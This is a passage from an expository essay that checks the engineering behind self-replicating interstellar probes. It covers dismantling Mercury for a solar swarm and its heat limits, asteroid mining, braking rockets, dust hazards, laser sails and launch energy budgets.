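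They also estimate that an AI able to simulate a human brain would weigh 260 tonnes with the technology they expect by 2050 to 2060: 40 for computers, 100 for solar cells, 100 for radiators to shed the heat, and 20 for everything else. This assumes $10^{20}$ calculations a second, and computers that do 100,000 times more per kilogram than an existing supercomputer. Matching what a brain can do without simulating it would take 100,000 times fewer calculations, according to the central estimate in Binder's work on automated industry. The computers would then weigh 400 grams and use about a kilowatt. The AI could therefore be the heaviest part of a probe or a negligible part of its weight, and a factory might need the equivalent of many brains.

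Hein and Baxter propose switching off the main AI between stars, where solar cells produce no power. A simpler system would have to look after the ship while cosmic rays damaged its circuits, and the AI would need shielding or a way to repair itself when it was switched back on.

They suggest testing the AI in simulations and on solar system projects such as asteroid mining, ideally far from the Sun, where signal delays make human help difficult. Such tests could show whether the AI copes with unfamiliar rock, but they could not fully test endurance. Running 1,000 machines for a year reveals many early failures, but not which parts wear out after fifty years.

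## Taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors

Step 4 of the argument needs factories that can turn a great deal of rock into solar collectors. In the best-known plan, Armstrong and Sandberg propose to mine the whole of Mercury, launch the material into orbit round the Sun, and use the power from the first collectors to launch more. They calculate that the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days. Their method draws on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury.

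Mercury has weak gravity and no atmosphere to slow a launch, and sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have an area of $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this ample because they picture mirrors made of film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

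### How the feedback loop works

The scheme rests on five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches the machines on Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
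- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.

The first array receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and supplies 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts is used to lift material off Mercury. Each kilogram needs 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the array lifts about 33 kilograms a second. Over five years that adds up to 5.3 million tonnes, half of which is made into 670 square kilometres of collectors.

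The energy from those collectors is then used to lift more material off Mercury. The table is a rough reconstruction of the growth from there, based on Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs rather than copied from their results.

| Year | Working collectors (km²) | Power supplied to Mercury (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 670 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 15 | 230,000 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 52 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
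| 25 | 9 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 35 | 170 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |

By this estimate, dismantling Mercury would take about 35 years, four years longer than in the published result, and 98 per cent of its mass would be removed in the last four years. The final collectors would start operating five years after that.

The doubling time is much shorter than the five-year processing time, although the two are easy to confuse and at least one forum commenter has done so. Each square kilometre of collector lifts enough material in a year for about 135 more, which start work five years later. The formula for construction delays on Earth, $g = a\,e^{-gL}$, applies here too. With $a$ at 135 a year and $L$ at five years, the growth rate $g$ is 0.98 a year and the doubling time is 0.7 years. Getting from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, which would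 take about 275 years if each took five years.

The processing time still matters a good deal:

| Processing time | Late doubling time | Time until Mercury is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 35 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |

The size of the first array matters much less, since one a hundred times smaller would add less than five years to the schedule. Mercury's day lasts 176 Earth days (Smith, 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*), so panels on the ground spend about three months at a time in darkness. Panels lying flat at the equator would average about a third of their peak output, which would delay the schedule by only a little over a year.

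### The machines the calculation leaves out

Lifting 33 kilograms a second means digging up and launching 2,900 tonnes a day from the start. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory would have processed about 12 tonnes a day. Armstrong and Sandberg count the energy for refining but leave out the mines, launchers and factories and the time needed to build them. Their model therefore shows how fast the power supply could grow if there were always enough machines to use it.

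The machines would also have to double about every eight months to keep pace, using local material for almost everything. Importing even a millionth of the collectors' mass from Earth would mean shipping about 165 trillion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg address this by assuming generally that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. If the factories could double only once every two years, the 55 doublings would take 110 years, however much power was available.

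Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, would rather build on Mars. Entering orbit round Mercury takes a velocity change of 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. The BepiColombo spacecraft, launched in 2018, needed nine planetary flybys in a journey planned to take seven years. Mercury's surface swings between 449 °C and −170 °C. Its crust is only about 1 per cent iron, compared with 14 per cent for the crust of Mars, because most of Mercury's iron is in its core.

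The shortage of iron is the least serious of these problems. Mercury's crust is 29 per cent silicon, 10 per cent magnesium and 7 per cent aluminium, which would be suitable for early collectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the change of material. Getting to Mercury is a more serious problem, but mainly for the first shipment.

Smith's swarm of 5.5 billion satellites orbiting Mars would supply about 18 terawatts within fifty years of the start of construction. That is roughly humanity's energy use in 2019, but only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. In the reconstruction above, the Mercury swarm passes 18 terawatts in its eleventh year. Smith's fifty years is therefore not a competing estimate for the kind of swarm the argument needs.

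### Heat

Almost all the energy sent to Mercury would end up as heat there, except for what the launched material carried away. Armstrong and Sandberg barely discuss this. They mention worries about how to cool the core and suggest that the core's heat might help power the project.

A surface of area $A$ at temperature $T$ can radiate at most $\sigma A T^4$ watts, where $\sigma$ is a physical constant. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), the whole of Mercury would radiate about $4 \times 10^{18}$ watts. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules. Dividing the heat the work produces by the heat the surface can shed gives the shortest possible time for the job. The times below come from this arithmetic, not from Armstrong and Sandberg's paper:

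| Surface temperature | 9 joules of heat per joule of lifting | 1 joule | 0.01 joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 121,000 years | 13,000 years | 134 years |
| 2,000 K | 7,600 years | 840 years | 8 years |
| 4,000 K | 470 years | 53 years | 6 months |

The column with nine joules of heat follows from the paper's assumptions if all the refining takes place on the planet. These times are also too short, because Mercury would have less surface to radiate heat from as it shrank. Correcting for that makes them about two-thirds longer, so 121,000 years becomes 200,000.

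*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a Substack post, makes the same objection. It assumes one joule of heat for each joule of lifting and considers several temperatures. Most of Mercury's minerals melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant solid it mentions, a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, melts at about 4,000. It concludes that heat would become the limiting factor around two decades in and delay completion by decades to millennia.

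That timing fits the reconstruction, in which the surface would reach 1,000 kelvin in about the 24th year if each joule of lifting came with nine joules of heat. Only about four-millionths of the planet would have been removed by then. If growth continued to year 35, the surface would need to be about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun, to radiate the heat away. The post gives 97,000 kelvin, but that assumes the Sun's entire output goes to Mercury. Most of the collectors would still be in processing when the last of the planet was removed, so the heat load would be far smaller, though it would still destroy the machinery.

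The plan would melt the machines, but it breaks no law of physics. Some critics go further and argue that it violates the second law of thermodynamics, because no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface. That limit does apply to mirrors, but collectors that turn sunlight into electricity, and then into a laser or microwave beam, can concentrate the energy further as long as they shed waste heat elsewhere.

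### Ways round the heat limit

The most obvious remedy is to refine the material in orbit, so that Mercury would have to shed only the waste heat from receiving power and launching rock. But to finish in 30 years at 1,000 kelvin, the equipment could lose only about 0.2 per cent of the energy that goes into lifting the rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launchers for their interstellar probes are at least 50 per cent efficient. At 50 per cent efficiency, launchers on Mercury would need radiators with about 450 times the planet's surface area.

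The departing rock could carry away some of the heat. Warming a kilogram by 600 degrees before launch takes about 0.3 megajoules, or 3 per cent of the energy needed to lift it. A launcher efficient enough to waste no more than that could shed all its waste heat this way while removing the crust. This would stop working at the core, which makes up most of the planet and is already too hot to absorb much more heat.

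Storing the heat in the ground wouldn't help for long. With the thermal properties the Substack post gives for rock, heat would penetrate only about 25 metres in ten years.

A more promising idea in the same post is for machines on the ground to throw rock only a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite would scoop it up. Throwing a kilogram 500 metres up takes about 2 kilojoules, less than a four-thousandth of the energy needed to escape Mercury. Most of the heat would then appear in the satellite, which could radiate it far from the mine. But the satellite would hit the rock at orbital speed, and nobody has shown that it could survive repeated impacts.

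### Using less of Mercury

All of this is much easier if nobody needs the whole planet. Collectors weighing 39 grams per square metre would form a complete swarm from 1 per cent of Mercury. The argument may not need a complete swarm either. One that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would still give its owner enormously more power than Earth uses. These are the shortest times if the surface stays at 1,000 kelvin and each joule of lifting still produces nine joules of heat:

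| Swarm | Weight per square metre | Share of Mercury mined | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.9 kg | 100% | 200,000 years |
| Complete | 39 g | 1% | 2,000 years |
| A thousandth of the Sun's light | 3.9 kg | 0.1% | 200 years |
| A thousandth of the Sun's light | 100 g | 0.0025% | 5 years |

The 100 grams in the last row is the weight of Binder's plastic solar film for use on Earth. The film would not survive the far stronger light and heat near Mercury, but its low weight is a reason to think that collectors could be much lighter than 3.9 kilograms. A small swarm of lightweight collectors passes the heat test even on pessimistic assumptions about waste.

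*Dyson Spheres* (2020), a study of the physics of such structures, points out that the pressure of sunlight limits how thin the collectors can be. For a sheet that absorbs all the light that hits it, this pressure balances the Sun's gravity at about 0.8 grams per square metre, at any distance from the Sun, because both forces weaken at the same rate. A lighter sheet would blow away unless something held it. Armstrong and Sandberg's thin film, if it were iron, would be about ten times heavier than this limit, not counting the struts.

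Leaving the collectors on Mercury's surface could also provide power quickly. Mercury intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight. (The Substack post gives a figure about 26 times too low.) Panels covering the planet, at the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, would supply almost 3,000 times humanity's present energy use. They wouldn't need to be launched, but half of them would be in darkness at any moment, and the power would still have to reach its users.

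### Asteroids

Asteroids avoid much of the heat problem because the work is spread over many small, cold bodies. Their gravity is also weak. Even leaving Ceres, the largest, takes about a seventieth as much energy per kilogram as leaving Mercury.

The asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but that is plenty for a thin swarm. Half the belt would supply a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with 28 grams of material per square metre. A swarm at that distance that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light, made from film as thin in mass per square metre as Binder's, would use about 0.2 per cent of the belt.

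One drawback of using the asteroid belt is that sunlight there is roughly 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so each collector would take much longer to produce the energy used to build it. Moving the material inward would also take a lot of energy. Slowing a kilogram enough for it to fall from the belt to Mercury's orbit takes about 40 megajoules, more than four times the energy needed to lift it off Mercury, and it would still have to slow down on arrival. Solar sails could move the material using the pressure of sunlight instead of fuel, but the journeys would take years. Miners could start with asteroids that come closer to the Sun, though these contain far less material in total.

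Asteroids look like a better source of material than Mercury for a swarm that catches a small share of the Sun's light, and perhaps for a complete swarm if the collectors are thin enough. Mercury is better only if the builders need a very large mass of material close to the Sun.

### How long a swarm would take

Published estimates of how long this would take range from decades to thousands of years, mainly because the assumed growth rates differ. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which reports a search for Dyson spheres around other stars, estimates that construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. It compares the project with cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took one to ten centuries. Those projects relied on human labour and did not produce more builders, so they are poor guides to how fast automated factories could work.

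The same work reports Dyson's reasoning that growth of about 1 per cent a year would reach the necessary scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years. At that rate an economy doubles about every 70 years, so Dyson was allowing for 43 to 57 doublings, about as many as the Mercury scheme needs. His estimate is longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years almost entirely because his doubling time is longer.

*Likely not even a microDyson*, a post on Sandberg's blog, estimates that the other rocky planets would take little longer than Mercury to dismantle and the gas giants a few centuries, assuming the same feedback loop. Heat would be an even greater obstacle than on Mercury, because larger planets have less surface area for their mass and removing each kilogram takes more energy.

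A forum writer who rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model estimates that a full swarm would take more than 20 years but less than 60 to build. The rebuilt model mostly uses asteroids and accounts for refining. The range implies an average doubling time of 4 to 13 months over 55 doublings, which is reasonable for a mature automated economy but unproven for factories in space. The writer calls the range a subjective opinion and has not published the model, so nobody else can check it.

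One reply suggested that the job could be much quicker. A colony of a million tonnes would have to grow by a factor of about 100 trillion, or 46 to 47 doublings, to reach the mass of Mercury. If it doubled every month, that would take about four years. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out heat, as the reply acknowledges, and it assumes a monthly doubling that somebody would have to demonstrate.

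Forecasters have been far more sceptical. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 46 people gave a combined probability of 0.3 per cent in response to *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024). AGI here means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A group this small is weak evidence, and the question covers only the first five years, so a swarm that takes 30 years to build could still be started after that.

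Very few people have used engineering calculations to estimate how long such projects would take. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), many writers expect them within a few years of advanced AI, but almost none state what the AI can do and then calculate how long the building would take. Epoch AI could name only one public attempt, Binder's work on solar power on Earth. It defends this kind of calculation with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It also acknowledges that it selected successful examples, and that such calculations are better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen.

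Armstrong and Sandberg's paper makes a good case that sunlight and raw material would not prevent a swarm from growing quickly, but its 31-year estimate for dismantling Mercury fails the heat test. A swarm that catches a thousandth of the Sun's light is a more reasonable target. Growing to that size from one square kilometre takes about 45 doublings, or 45 years if the machines double once a year and a little under four if they double every month.

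## What a probe needs and what it costs to launch

A solar swarm would supply power, and step 5 of the argument is to use some of it to launch the probes. The energy for launching and the fuel for braking depend first on the mass of the replicator, and both rise in proportion to it. This mass is the least certain number in the subject. Armstrong and Sandberg use 30 grams in their main case and 500 tonnes as an upper limit, which is about 17 million times as much.

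### How heavy a replicator has to be

The argument for 30 grams comes from biology. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs half a trillionth of a gram and copies itself in many environments. The smallest seeds weigh about a millionth of a gram. A one-gram acorn grows into an oak, which Armstrong and Sandberg regard as a giant solar-powered acorn factory. An asteroid is harsher than a forest floor, so they allow 30 times the weight of the acorn. They think this is enough for an AI and manipulator arms, and they suggest a body like a centipede's, with something like roots to extract minerals from the rock.

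The instructions would add almost no mass, since less than a billionth of a gram of DNA could hold the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's lunar factory. But computers that match one brain would weigh 400 grams by Hein and Baxter's projections, or 13 times as much as the whole replicator, not counting their power supply. An acorn grows into a tree without a brain, so perhaps the replicator could follow a fixed plan at first and build its computer later.

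The figure of 500 tonnes rounds up the 443-tonne seed mass given in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980). Some later accounts give 433 tonnes, which is presumably a slip. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the seed's main equipment in enough detail for an engineer to at least begin drawing it, including mining robots, chemical and metal processors, robots to make and assemble parts, a central computer with six backup memories, and power plants that start at 412 megawatts.

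The seed's mass is still a rough guess. Freitas's table lists it as 443 tonnes, which is exactly what remains of a round 1,000-tonne payload after subtracting all the other items. Armstrong and Sandberg call his assumptions "extraordinarily conservative", but he assumed ore-processing equipment ten times better than any that existed in 1980. Without that improvement the seed would be heavier, so 500 tonnes isn't a safe upper limit.

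A 30-gram replicator, if one is possible, would need 24 doublings to grow to 500 tonnes, which would add only 24 years at one doubling a year. Anyone who could build one would therefore have little reason to send a 500-tonne replicator instead. Nobody has built either, and the only evidence that the 30-gram version is possible is that living things of that size exist.

### Stopping at the other end

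The launcher stays at home, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed:

$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{u}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass before braking, $m_1$ is the mass left afterwards and $u$ is the effective speed of the exhaust. The function tanh levels off at 1, which keeps the result below the speed of light. The exhaust speed depends on the share $\eta$ of the rocket's mass that turns into energy:

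$$\frac{u}{c} = \sqrt{2\eta - \eta^2}$$

Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, converts about 0.375 per cent of their mass. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket, which lowers $\eta$ to 0.356 per cent and gives an exhaust speed of 0.0843c. To stop from 0.8c, the rocket then needs

$$\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{\tanh^{-1}(0.8)}{0.0843} = \frac{1.099}{0.0843} \approx 13$$

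That is a mass ratio of about 450,000. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs nearly 14 tonnes of rocket, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. These are their starting masses for each type of engine:

| Speed before braking | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kg | **31 tonnes** |
| 0.8c | 208 grams | **14 tonnes** | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | **3.2 kg** | 1.3 billion tonnes | about 490 times the mass of Earth |

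They then use the three cases in bold, with the masses rounded up to 35 tonnes for fission at 0.5c, 15 tonnes for fusion at 0.8c and 5 kilograms for antimatter at 0.99c.

A probe's fuelled mass depends exponentially on its rocket's exhaust speed, so a modest change in the engine can have an enormous effect. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and their assumptions about dust the two weakest parts of their design. Their fission rocket uses 90 per cent of the energy available from its uranium. At 50 per cent, the 31 tonnes would become about 3,500 tonnes. Sandberg's *Space races* gives fusion a higher exhaust speed of 0.119c, which would cut the 14-tonne probe to about 300 kilograms.

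Freitas's ship is a useful check on Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket because it is based on Daedalus, a detailed design for an uncrewed fusion ship by members of the British Interplanetary Society. Freitas's ship would need a mass of 107,000 tonnes to bring a 1,000-tonne payload to rest from 0.12c, while Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket would need about 4,200 tonnes. If their rocket performed only as well as Daedalus, it would need some 90 trillion tonnes to stop 30 grams from 0.8c. Freitas's ship also has no launcher, so it carries another stage to get up to speed and weighs 10.7 million tonnes at departure.

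The last part of the braking is especially hard to believe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket gradually feeds its own engine into the exhaust, so that only the replicator is left at the end. When the probe is down to 60 grams, it is still moving at almost 0.06c. Half of that mass is the replicator. The fusion engine can weigh only about 1.5 grams, and nobody has proposed how to build one that light.

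Their fuel would also change on the way, because half of any stock of tritium decays into helium-3 every 12 years. The helium-3 can still fuse with deuterium. This reaction releases slightly more energy than deuterium-tritium fusion and puts more of it into charged particles, which a magnetic field can direct, but the mixture is considerably harder to ignite.

A probe sent to a very distant galaxy could slow down without a rocket. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so it could arrive with little speed left. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a one-kilogram probe of this kind, launched at 0.99c with only enough propellant to steer. This method doesn't work for trips to other stars in the Milky Way.

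A magnetic sail would slow a probe headed for a nearby star. It is a loop of superconducting wire carrying a current, and its magnetic field deflects the charged gas in the probe's path. This transfers some of the probe's momentum to the gas, so the probe slows without burning fuel. At the gas density Sandberg uses, a field 1,000 kilometres across would sweep up about 7,400 tonnes of gas per light-year. That should be enough to stop a 500-tonne probe within roughly a light-year. A fusion rocket able to stop the same replicator from 0.8c would weigh 250 million tonnes.

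This estimate leaves out the weight of the wire and treats all the gas as charged, though much of it near the Sun is not. The drag also weakens as the probe slows, so a small rocket would have to do the last of the braking. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out magnetic sails to keep their assumptions conservative. Nobody has flown one, but they look better than rockets for stopping anything heavy.

### Dust, radiation and spare probes

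At these speeds, hitting a speck of dust can release as much energy as a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade, and repair itself afterwards. At 0.99c, a grain of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy.

If space contains $\rho$ dangerous grains per unit of volume, a probe with a front of area $A$ that travels a distance $d$ will hit $dA\rho$ of them on average. The chance of hitting none is $e^{-dA\rho}$, so for one probe to arrive on average, the sender has to launch

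$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

For the farthest galaxies within reach at 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg get $R = 30.7$ with a probe that presents only one square centimetre to the dust. They round this up to 40 probes per galaxy to "guarantee" an arrival, but 40 probes give about a 73 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and a 99 per cent chance would take about 140. For nearer galaxies, 40 is more than enough. At 0.5c and 0.8c, $R$ stays below 2, and they assume two probes per galaxy.

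These numbers depend heavily on the dust and on the shape of the probe. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the figure of 30.7 would rise to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this would make it hard to travel beyond the nearest galaxies. A 15-tonne probe with the density of water and a front of one square centimetre would be a needle 150 kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the rocket can fold itself this thin while it coasts, but they don't explain how. They also leave out shielding, which a thicker probe could carry.

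The journey to a nearby star is much safer. Most grains between the stars are less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across and would hit a probe at 0.8c with around a tenth of a joule. Larger grains are the danger, and astronomers don't know how common they are. Sandberg takes a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, about a tenth of a millimetre wide, as a plausible hazard. Even if all the dust on the way to the nearest star came in grains of that size, a probe with a front of one square centimetre would have a 1 per cent chance of hitting one, and a probe with a front of one square metre would hit about 100.

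Sandberg also works out how fast a probe could hit such a grain and still hold together. His limit is the speed at which the impact has enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe:

$$\gamma_{\text{max}} = 1 + \frac{km}{m_{\text{dust}}\,c^2}$$

Here $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, $m$ is the mass of the probe, and $k$ is 66 megajoules per kilogram, the value for diamond. For his grain, this gives:

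| Mass of probe | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 30 grams | 0.13c |
| 1 kg | 0.63c |
| 10 kg | 0.97c |
| 15 tonnes | no practical limit |

A real probe would fail well before every bond broke, so these speeds overestimate what it could survive. They show that a bare 30-gram replicator with some weightless means of stopping would be fragile. A heavy braking rocket would at least give the replicator some shielding.

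Gas would hit a probe more steadily than dust. At high speed, the thin hydrogen between the stars would act as a beam of protons. By Sandberg's formula, it would deliver about 24 kilowatts per square metre at 0.8c, 18 times the strength of sunlight at Earth, and twice that at 0.87c. He calculates that a one-metre cube would still stay below the melting point of iron up to about 0.997c, and that a thin rod could go faster. The main danger is that the protons would damage electronics and slowly break up materials, so the probe would need a thick shield or a magnetic field to deflect them. The amount of shielding depends on the design, and Sandberg doesn't estimate it.

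Energy sets an upper limit on a probe's speed. If a civilisation makes a fraction $f$ of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into their motion, the probes can reach $c\sqrt{1-f^2}$, which is 0.87c for an even split. Nobody knows how to convert matter that completely, so engines, brakes and dust would limit probes to much lower speeds.

### Tracks, lasers and particle beams

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch their probes with a fixed installation, because a rocket that had to speed up as well as slow down would need its enormous mass ratio twice over. One candidate is a coilgun, a row of electromagnets that switch on and off in turn to pull the probe along. They assume an efficiency of at least 50 per cent. They don't give the length of the track, but it follows from the acceleration $a$ that the probe feels:

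$$L = \frac{(\gamma - 1)\,c^2}{a}$$

| Final speed | Track length at 100,000 g | Track length at 1,000 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 460,000 km | 46 million km |
| 0.5c | 14 million km | 9.5 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| 0.8c | 61 million km | 41 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| 0.99c | 560 million km | 370 times the Earth–Sun distance |

At 100,000 times Earth's gravity (100,000 g), reaching 0.8c takes about seven minutes and a track 0.4 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Near the end, the probe would pass a metre of coils every four billionths of a second. Electromagnetic guns on Earth reach a few kilometres a second, while 0.8c is 240,000 kilometres a second. The track would also have to stay straight, although its two ends would naturally orbit the Sun at different speeds. During the acceleration, a one-metre column of fuel as dense as water would exert a pressure of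 nearly 10,000 atmospheres on its base.

A laser does away with the track. Light bounces off a reflective sail on the probe and pushes it forward. Most of the energy stays in the reflected light at first, but the share that goes into the probe rises as it speeds up. For a perfect mirror that reflects the beam once, the light needed to bring a probe of mass $m$ from rest to speed $v$ is

$$E = \frac{mc^2}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1 + v/c}{1 - v/c}} - 1\right)$$

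By this formula, 18 per cent of the light's energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy at a final speed of 0.2c, 42 per cent at 0.5c and 67 per cent at 0.8c. The laser also wastes some energy, so this kind of launcher would fall short of the assumed 50 per cent efficiency at 0.5c and would need a 75 per cent efficient laser to reach it at 0.8c.

The sail also limits the acceleration. Breakthrough Starshot's designers hoped for a sail weighing 0.1 grams per square metre that could survive 10 gigawatts of light on each square metre. Alone, it would accelerate at about 68,000 g. With a probe as heavy as the sail attached, the acceleration would fall to 34,000 g. To accelerate a 15-tonne probe at that rate, the sail would have to be 14 kilometres across and the beam would need $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ watts, 15 million times the power of Starshot's.

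A particle beam would push against a magnetic field around the probe. Particles carry more momentum than light for the same energy, so less energy is wasted while the probe is slow, and the equipment that catches the beam might later work as a magnetic sail to slow the probe. A charged beam would have limited range because its particles repel one another and bend in the Sun's magnetic field. The beam would therefore have to be neutral, and extremely well aimed. Armstrong and Sandberg mention particle beams as an alternative but don't work out a design, and far more people have worked on lasers.

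### Where laser sails stand

Starshot planned to shine 100 million small lasers on a sail four or five metres wide for ten minutes. The craft would weigh about as much as a paperclip, reach 0.2c and fly past Alpha Centauri about 20 years later. It had no way to stop and no room for a replicator, so even a complete success would have tested only the launch part of a self-replicating probe mission.

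Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the project as abandoned and quotes its executive director, Pete Worden, saying that it is "on hold". Jim Benford, a physicist who led the project's sail team for several years, disagrees, arguing in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026) that the first phase was only meant to check whether anything made the idea impossible, and that nothing did. He puts the results at technology readiness level 2, which on NASA's nine-step scale means people have worked out the concept but not yet shown by experiment that it works. The final report is still unpublished.

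The lasers are furthest from ready. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, says the array is about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art in size and power. Researchers have combined the beams of tens of lasers in the laboratory, according to Scientific American. One physicist it interviewed puts the present price at $100 per watt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. The price would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt. Full automation might well achieve that, since the lasers are identical and suited to mass production. Keeping 100 million of them in phase through a turbulent atmosphere is a separate problem, though builders who already had industry in space could avoid the atmosphere by putting the array there.

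Sail research has moved faster. *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026) reports a test of a silicon nitride mirror two millimetres wide and 200 billionths of a metre thick. Millions of tiny holes made it reflective, and thin tethers held it in place. A 210-watt beam pushed it 1.75 thousandths of a millimetre, roughly 10,000 times as far as anyone had previously measured for a single-layer mirror of this kind. The movement took about 50 millionths of a second, an average acceleration of over 100 g.

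Within a few thousandths of a second, heat had bent the mirror back the other way. Simulations by Norder and colleagues suggest that the mirror starts to buckle when its centre is only about 8 °C warmer than its edge. The beam had 3 per cent of the intensity Starshot needs and stayed on for four seconds, while a launch would take minutes. Air helped cool the mirror, so Norder and colleagues expect much worse buckling in a vacuum. The material survived, but a real sail would also have to keep its shape while accelerating at about 40,000 g.

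A sail must also stay in the beam, and it can veer off within milliseconds, too quickly to correct from the ground. Benford reports that small cone-shaped sails have ridden a microwave beam stably in experiments, and that flat sails with fine surface patterns should steer themselves. Outside the laboratory, Starlust's *Can solar sails send humans to another star?* counts only a handful of successful demonstrations of light-driven sails, including Japan's IKAROS. Those used sunlight, which is millions of times weaker than Starshot's beam.

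A Starshot-sized laser could also push heavier craft, but more slowly. Benford says that in the cheapest designs, speed falls with the fourth root of mass. If a one-gram craft reaches 0.2c, a 30-gram craft would reach 0.085c and a 500-tonne craft 0.0013c, both without brakes. The lighter craft would reach the nearest star in about 50 years and the heavier in over 3,000.

### The energy bill

A moving object has a kinetic energy of $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$. For the 15-tonne fusion probe at 0.8c, that comes to

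$$0.667 \times 15{,}000 \times (3 \times 10^8)^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{20} \text{ joules}$$

Sending 30 grams of useful cargo with a 50 per cent efficient launcher would take $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ joules, nearly three years of the world's present energy use.

Launching probes at lower speeds takes far less energy. Assuming the same fusion brakes and launcher, the table shows launch energy as the time the world now takes to use that much.

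| Speed | Time to nearest star | Energy with a 30-gram replicator | Energy with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 42 years | 4 seconds | 2.4 years |
| 0.5c | 8.5 years | 8 hours | 15,000 years |
| 0.8c | 5.3 years | 3 years | 48 million years |

Sending 500 tonnes at 0.1c takes slightly less energy than sending 30 grams at 0.8c. A sender willing to wait 42 years could therefore use Freitas's heavy machine instead of relying on something like an artificial acorn. With engines no better than those of Daedalus, sending the heavy probe at 0.1c would take as much energy as the world uses in about 35 years, which is still a tiny amount for the owner of a solar swarm. Fast probes need so much energy mainly because of braking, so a working magnetic sail would greatly reduce the energy needed to launch them.

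Armstrong and Sandberg's best-known result applies this arithmetic to every galaxy within reach. Two fusion probes for each of the 762 million galaxies in range at 0.8c make 1.5 billion probes, with a combined kinetic energy of $1.4 \times 10^{30}$ joules, and the launcher doubles that. A complete swarm that turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power would supply it in 21,600 seconds, which is six hours. Their totals for all four kinds of probe are:

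| Brakes | Speed | Galaxies | Full swarm's output, 30-gram replicators | Full swarm's output, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last column multiplies the figure for the whole probe, including its brakes, by 17 million. Armstrong and Sandberg note that even 11,400 years is very short on a cosmic scale, and that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading from there could cut the energy by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But a project that takes six hours could surprise rivals on Earth, whereas one that takes 11,400 years would last longer than recorded history.

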